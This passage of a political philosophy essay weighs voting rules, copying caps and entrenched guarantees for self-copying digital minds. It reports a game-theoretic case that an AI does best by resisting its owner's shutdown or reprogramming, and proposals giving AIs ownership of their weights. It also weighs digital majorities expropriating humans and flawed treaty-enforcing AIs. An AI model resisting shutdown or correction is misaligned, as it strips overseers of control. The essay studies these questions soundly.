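In 1942 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilising repeat offenders and called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man". Shulman and Bostrom accept that a state would infringe reproductive liberty if it applied limits on copying to humans as we are now. Bostrom and Shulman argue that this freedom needs adapting for minds with superhuman powers of reproduction, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires. That seems right for Ada's ninety-ninth copy but less obviously right for her first, especially if copying is the only way she can have a family. A cap could allow for this by guaranteeing everyone one or two new minds over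 a lifetime and rationing the rest.

Besides restricting liberty, a cap on copying would prevent new lives. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, on many moral views, creating good new lives is very valuable and failing to create them on a vast scale would be a catastrophe. On those views, a tight cap sacrifices an enormous amount of happiness to keep a voting rule. Sharing votes among copies instead would allow those people to live.

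Somebody will also break the limit. Suppose Ada makes 21 copies without permits. If the state gives them votes, she wins the river vote and pays only a fine. If the state deletes them, it kills 21 people for Ada's offence. If it lets them live without votes, it no longer has one vote per person. Bostrom and Shulman are willing to restrict the political power of illegal copies, which adds a small voting reform to a policy of controlling creation. I doubt that any version of the policy can do without one.

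Punishing Ada deters her only if she minds the punishment. A law could divide her property and her vote among the copies, but each would get a small fraction, perhaps too little to live on, and if Ada cared only about the river, she wouldn't mind losing them. Bostrom and Shulman expect some groups of minds to be willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, and suggest aiming sanctions at the goal instead. A court could annul the river vote and bar the proposal for ten years, while letting the copies vote on everything else. But then an opponent could get the proposal barred by secretly making copies who supported it.

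How much monitoring this requires depends on what the state wants to prevent. An unlicensed copy on a hidden machine can't affect an election until she enrols, so a state that only wanted honest counts could check licences at the polling station and leave private computers alone. But unlicensed copies would then form a hidden population without votes. To keep votes equal among everyone alive, the state has to prevent unlicensed copying, which means watching any hardware that can run a mind. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that cryptography may make some activity on that hardware easier to hide.

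Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as one mind. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, lists this as a likely difficulty. If each running instance of a program needs a permit, a company that answers a million customers at once needs a million permits. But Ada may try to register as a program if one permit covers all of a program's instances, because she could then make copies without getting more permits.

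Other countries are a harder problem. Ada could copy herself abroad and bring the copies home, but a state can deal with that by setting conditions for citizenship, as it does for other migrants. It can't control how large its neighbours become. If a neighbour's digital population doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, while the capped population grew by about 10%. *Digital People FAQ* predicts that digital people will become the dominant military and political players because of their numbers and speed, so a country that limits copying could keep its elections fair but lose the power to decide anything through them.

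Governments may conclude that they have to permit copying because less scrupulous governments will. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* discusses the same excuse among companies racing to build brain emulations and finds it self-fulfilling, since each company that acts on it gives the others more reason to do the same. This is a good argument for a treaty, but it is less useful to a small country whose neighbour has already refused to sign one. A country can change its voting rule alone, however, and doing so leaves the population free to grow.

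### When copies are the majority

Perhaps the copies should win when they outnumber everyone else, since they also have to live under the law. Democracies don't cancel people's votes because their parents had large families, even if the parents wanted more children to help their party. *Digital People FAQ* describes a scenario based on this view, in which copies have full rights and regulators let large groups of digital people form states that set their own rules. If each copy of Ada is a person, her neighbours aren't entitled to rule her just because they arrived first.

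The difficulty is that copying can produce a new majority whether or not anyone copies to win the vote. Suppose ten of the original hundred are surgeons, and a hospital makes ten copies of each because it needs more surgeons. If the surgeons split 4 to 6 on the river, as the country does, the vote becomes 80 to 120 and the proposal still fails. If they happen to split 7 to 3 in favour, it passes by 110 to 90. The hospital didn't make the copies to get the river cleaned, and I find it hard to call the new majority illegitimate. A country's majority can change in the same way when a prosperous region attracts settlers.

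If the hospital instead chose which surgeons to copy by asking their views on the river, the ballots could be the same, and each copy would be as much a person as before. However, the hospital would have picked the voters to get the result it wanted, so the vote would no longer constrain it. A court could try to separate the two cases by motive, but the hospital would say it had copied the better surgeons, and that would be true of some of them.

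The copies themselves have a reason to want limits on further copying. Once the Adas have won by 139 to 60, a richer supporter of the other side can make 80 copies of himself and defeat them by 140 to 139. If majorities of copies are legitimate, so is that one. The argument from equal standing therefore strongly supports counting copies who already exist, but it gives almost no support to unlimited further copying, which would leave nobody who exists now, copy or original, with a secure share of power.

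A limit on copying also favors people who copied themselves before it took effect. If Ada's existing copies are legal and nobody else may make new ones, her lineage keeps a majority that no other lineage is allowed to build. A country that plans to accept existing copies and restrict new ones should do so before any lineage has a majority.

### Rights without votes

The third approach treats digital minds roughly as the law treats corporations, which can own property and sue but can't vote. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that letting corporations vote would give the people in charge of them several votes, which is also the problem in Ada's case.

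In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for such rights on grounds that don't depend on whether AIs are conscious. They are concerned with violence between humans and capable AIs whose goals conflict. Under present law, they argue, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. The owner does best by shutting the AI down or reprogramming it, the AI does best by resisting, and each expects this of the other, although both would gain from peace. Forbidding arbitrary shutdown won't fix this, because humans can't credibly promise to honour the ban as AIs grow more capable, and because such a right mostly benefits one side by making the other worse off. Rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages would help because they allow trade. Each exchange leaves both sides a little better off, and attacking a trading partner would mean losing the gains from many future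 exchanges.

*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give an AI ownership of its own weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and of the computing power it needs. This ownership would be as inalienable as a human's right to bodily integrity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which humans have never needed. It would prevent anyone from reloading a saved copy that had objected to being reloaded.

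Such a package would give Ada a good deal of protection but no say about the river. Suppose, as before, that 20 of the original hundred are digital and that the humans oppose the proposal by 56 to 24. If the state withholds the vote from all digital minds, the proposal fails 56 to 24 whatever Ada does. But all 20 digital minds lose votes they already had, including 19 who have never copied themselves to win anything. Excluding only new copies would be less unfair.

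In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications for voting with nearly the same argument as the one against Ada's copies. He said the very poor had no will of their own, so their votes would give a rich man a larger share in elections. Britain eventually addressed this problem by introducing the secret ballot in 1872, which let tenants vote against their landlords without the landlords knowing, and by extending the vote to poorer men. Blackstone's argument looks weak in hindsight because poor men did have wills of their own, which could be protected. A secret ballot can't protect copies from a maker who chose their convictions in advance. The argument may therefore be stronger for new copies than it was for farm labourers, but it weakens with every year the copies live apart.

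Whether rights last without votes is partly a historical question. The US Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave Black citizens the same rights as white citizens to make contracts, own property and sue, which is close to Salib and Goldstein's package. Black men in the South gained the vote soon afterwards, but from about 1890 Southern states took it away. In Louisiana, the number of Black registered voters fell from more than 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. The Act remained law, but many states drew jurors from the voter rolls, so losing the vote also kept Black people off the juries that heard their cases. Officials also had little to fear from neglecting Black schools or ignoring violence against Black people.

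Foreign residents are a more encouraging case, since many countries protect their property reasonably well without letting them vote in national elections. But foreign residents can usually complain to their own government or move elsewhere, and a copy might not be able to do either.

Trade could make up for some of this, as Salib and Goldstein hope, but it protects a population better than any one member. An employer who needs a copy of Ada doesn't need any particular copy. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to push towards frequently erasing "obsolete" minds and replacing them with more productive ones. A copy who earns only enough to keep running also can't afford to sue. If digital minds instead became so powerful that nobody dared mistreat them, they probably wouldn't need to ask for the vote.

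Excellent lives may not make up for denying digital minds the vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* answers a similar claim of compensation with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: he can't justify stealing 1,000 dollars from a colleague by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise. It wouldn't settle much either if digital minds said they didn't want to vote. *Futures with Digital Minds* accepts that some may have no interest in politics, but notes that companies have reasons to train them not to claim rights.

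### Shares that no vote can change

Whatever voting rule a country uses, it can put some things beyond the reach of a vote. An entrenched right not to be deleted would protect the Adas if they were a minority, and an entrenched share of resources would protect humans if they were the minority. Such guarantees also weaken the motive for copying. Ada makes copies when winning is worth more to her than the copies cost, and winning is worth less to her if she can't lose her home or her life in a vote.

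The compromise that Shulman and Bostrom favour would be such a guarantee. It gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They estimate that this split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything if only total welfare matters, and that for ordinary humans it may be more than 90% as good as keeping everything. If the two sides fought for the whole at even odds, each could expect only about half of its best outcome. Both should therefore prefer the split, as should anyone unsure which side has the better moral claim.

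The human half of that calculation depends heavily on growth. If the economy grew to 10,000 times its current size, 0.01% of it would equal everything humanity produces now. If it grew to only 100 times its current size, 0.01% would equal a hundredth of what humanity produces now, and most humans would be destitute. During the transition, a guarantee would have to be an absolute amount, or a percentage that started high and fell as the economy grew.

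Bostrom and Shulman list several possible minimums. One is a fantastically good life for everybody. Another is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person, or 0.0008% of the total for eight billion people. The largest, which they consider the hardest to defend, would leave present-day humanity in control of a significant fraction of natural resources and wealth, for example 10%. That is a thousand times the share in the compromise, which leaves a lot to bargain over.

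A fixed share for humans as a group doesn't shrink when digital minds multiply, but it can lose value in other ways. Digital minds need not suffer from pollution, so a digital majority might let rivers turn toxic without taking anyone's money. Humans would need entrenched protection for the air, water and land that keep them alive, as well as for their money.

The bigger problem is making the guarantee last. Amending it would have to require the consent of the people it protects, because an ordinary supermajority rule isn't enough. Even if amendments needed nine tenths of the vote, 900 digital minds could outvote 100 humans. A consent requirement might not hold either, since it is only a legal text and the digital minds may have most of the soldiers.

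Breaking the bargain would increase what digital minds had by only about one part in 10,000, so any conflict in which they lost more than that would leave them worse off. They might also worry about the precedent. *Against Coercion* predicts that there will be many separate AI systems, which would want the social contract to protect them from one another as well as from humans. If the strongest expropriated humans, the next weakest party could reasonably expect to be next. But 0.01% of a vast economy is still a vast amount, and minds that cared only about total welfare would always have a reason to take it.

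The speed of digital minds makes this worse. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and expropriations keep happening at their historical rate, but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. If a society whose members run a thousand times as fast as humans seized a minority's property once a century by its own clock, humans would face ten seizures a year.

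As a remedy, Bostrom and Shulman propose the *treaty bot*, an AI built to enforce an agreement. Two parties who distrust each other could build one together so that both understood it, but this fails if one plants a flaw that the other can't spot. Alternatively, the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable party could inspect it. This avoids that problem, provided that the less capable party can build a bot good enough to enforce the agreement. Humans would have to do so before they fell too far behind.

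The other remedy is to fill the population with digital minds who want to keep the bargain, which raises the question of whether anyone should choose their convictions for them. Shulman and Bostrom observe that parents routinely teach children to respect existing institutions, but that a plan to instil this respect by genetically engineering sperm and eggs would be much more controversial.

### When to change the vote and when to control creation

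A cap on copying works best if the country adopts it before anyone has made many copies. Once millions of copies exist, a cap can only slow further growth, and the country has to choose between accepting their majority, excluding them, and changing how it counts their votes.

How practical it is to limit copying also depends on the hardware. If running a mind takes a large data centre, control is fairly practical because a state can license the few companies that own one. If a mind can run on a household computer, enforcing the limit means searching homes. Lineage votes would also be hard to administer then, because officials would still need to trace descent, but they could do it when a voter enrolled.

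The case for controlling creation is stronger if makers can design new minds from scratch, because a cap on new minds covers those with no original, while a rule that makes copies share a vote doesn't. The case is also stronger if copies diverge quickly. If they become separate people within months, a shared vote soon becomes unjust, and it is better to limit how many people end up in that position. If they remain nearly identical for decades, sharing a vote harms them less.

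Changing the voting system looks better than limiting copying when copies do a lot of good, either through their work or by having lives worth living, and other countries won't agree to limits. A country that keeps its population small under those conditions gives up a lot, and it may lose its independence before it benefits from having protected its elections.
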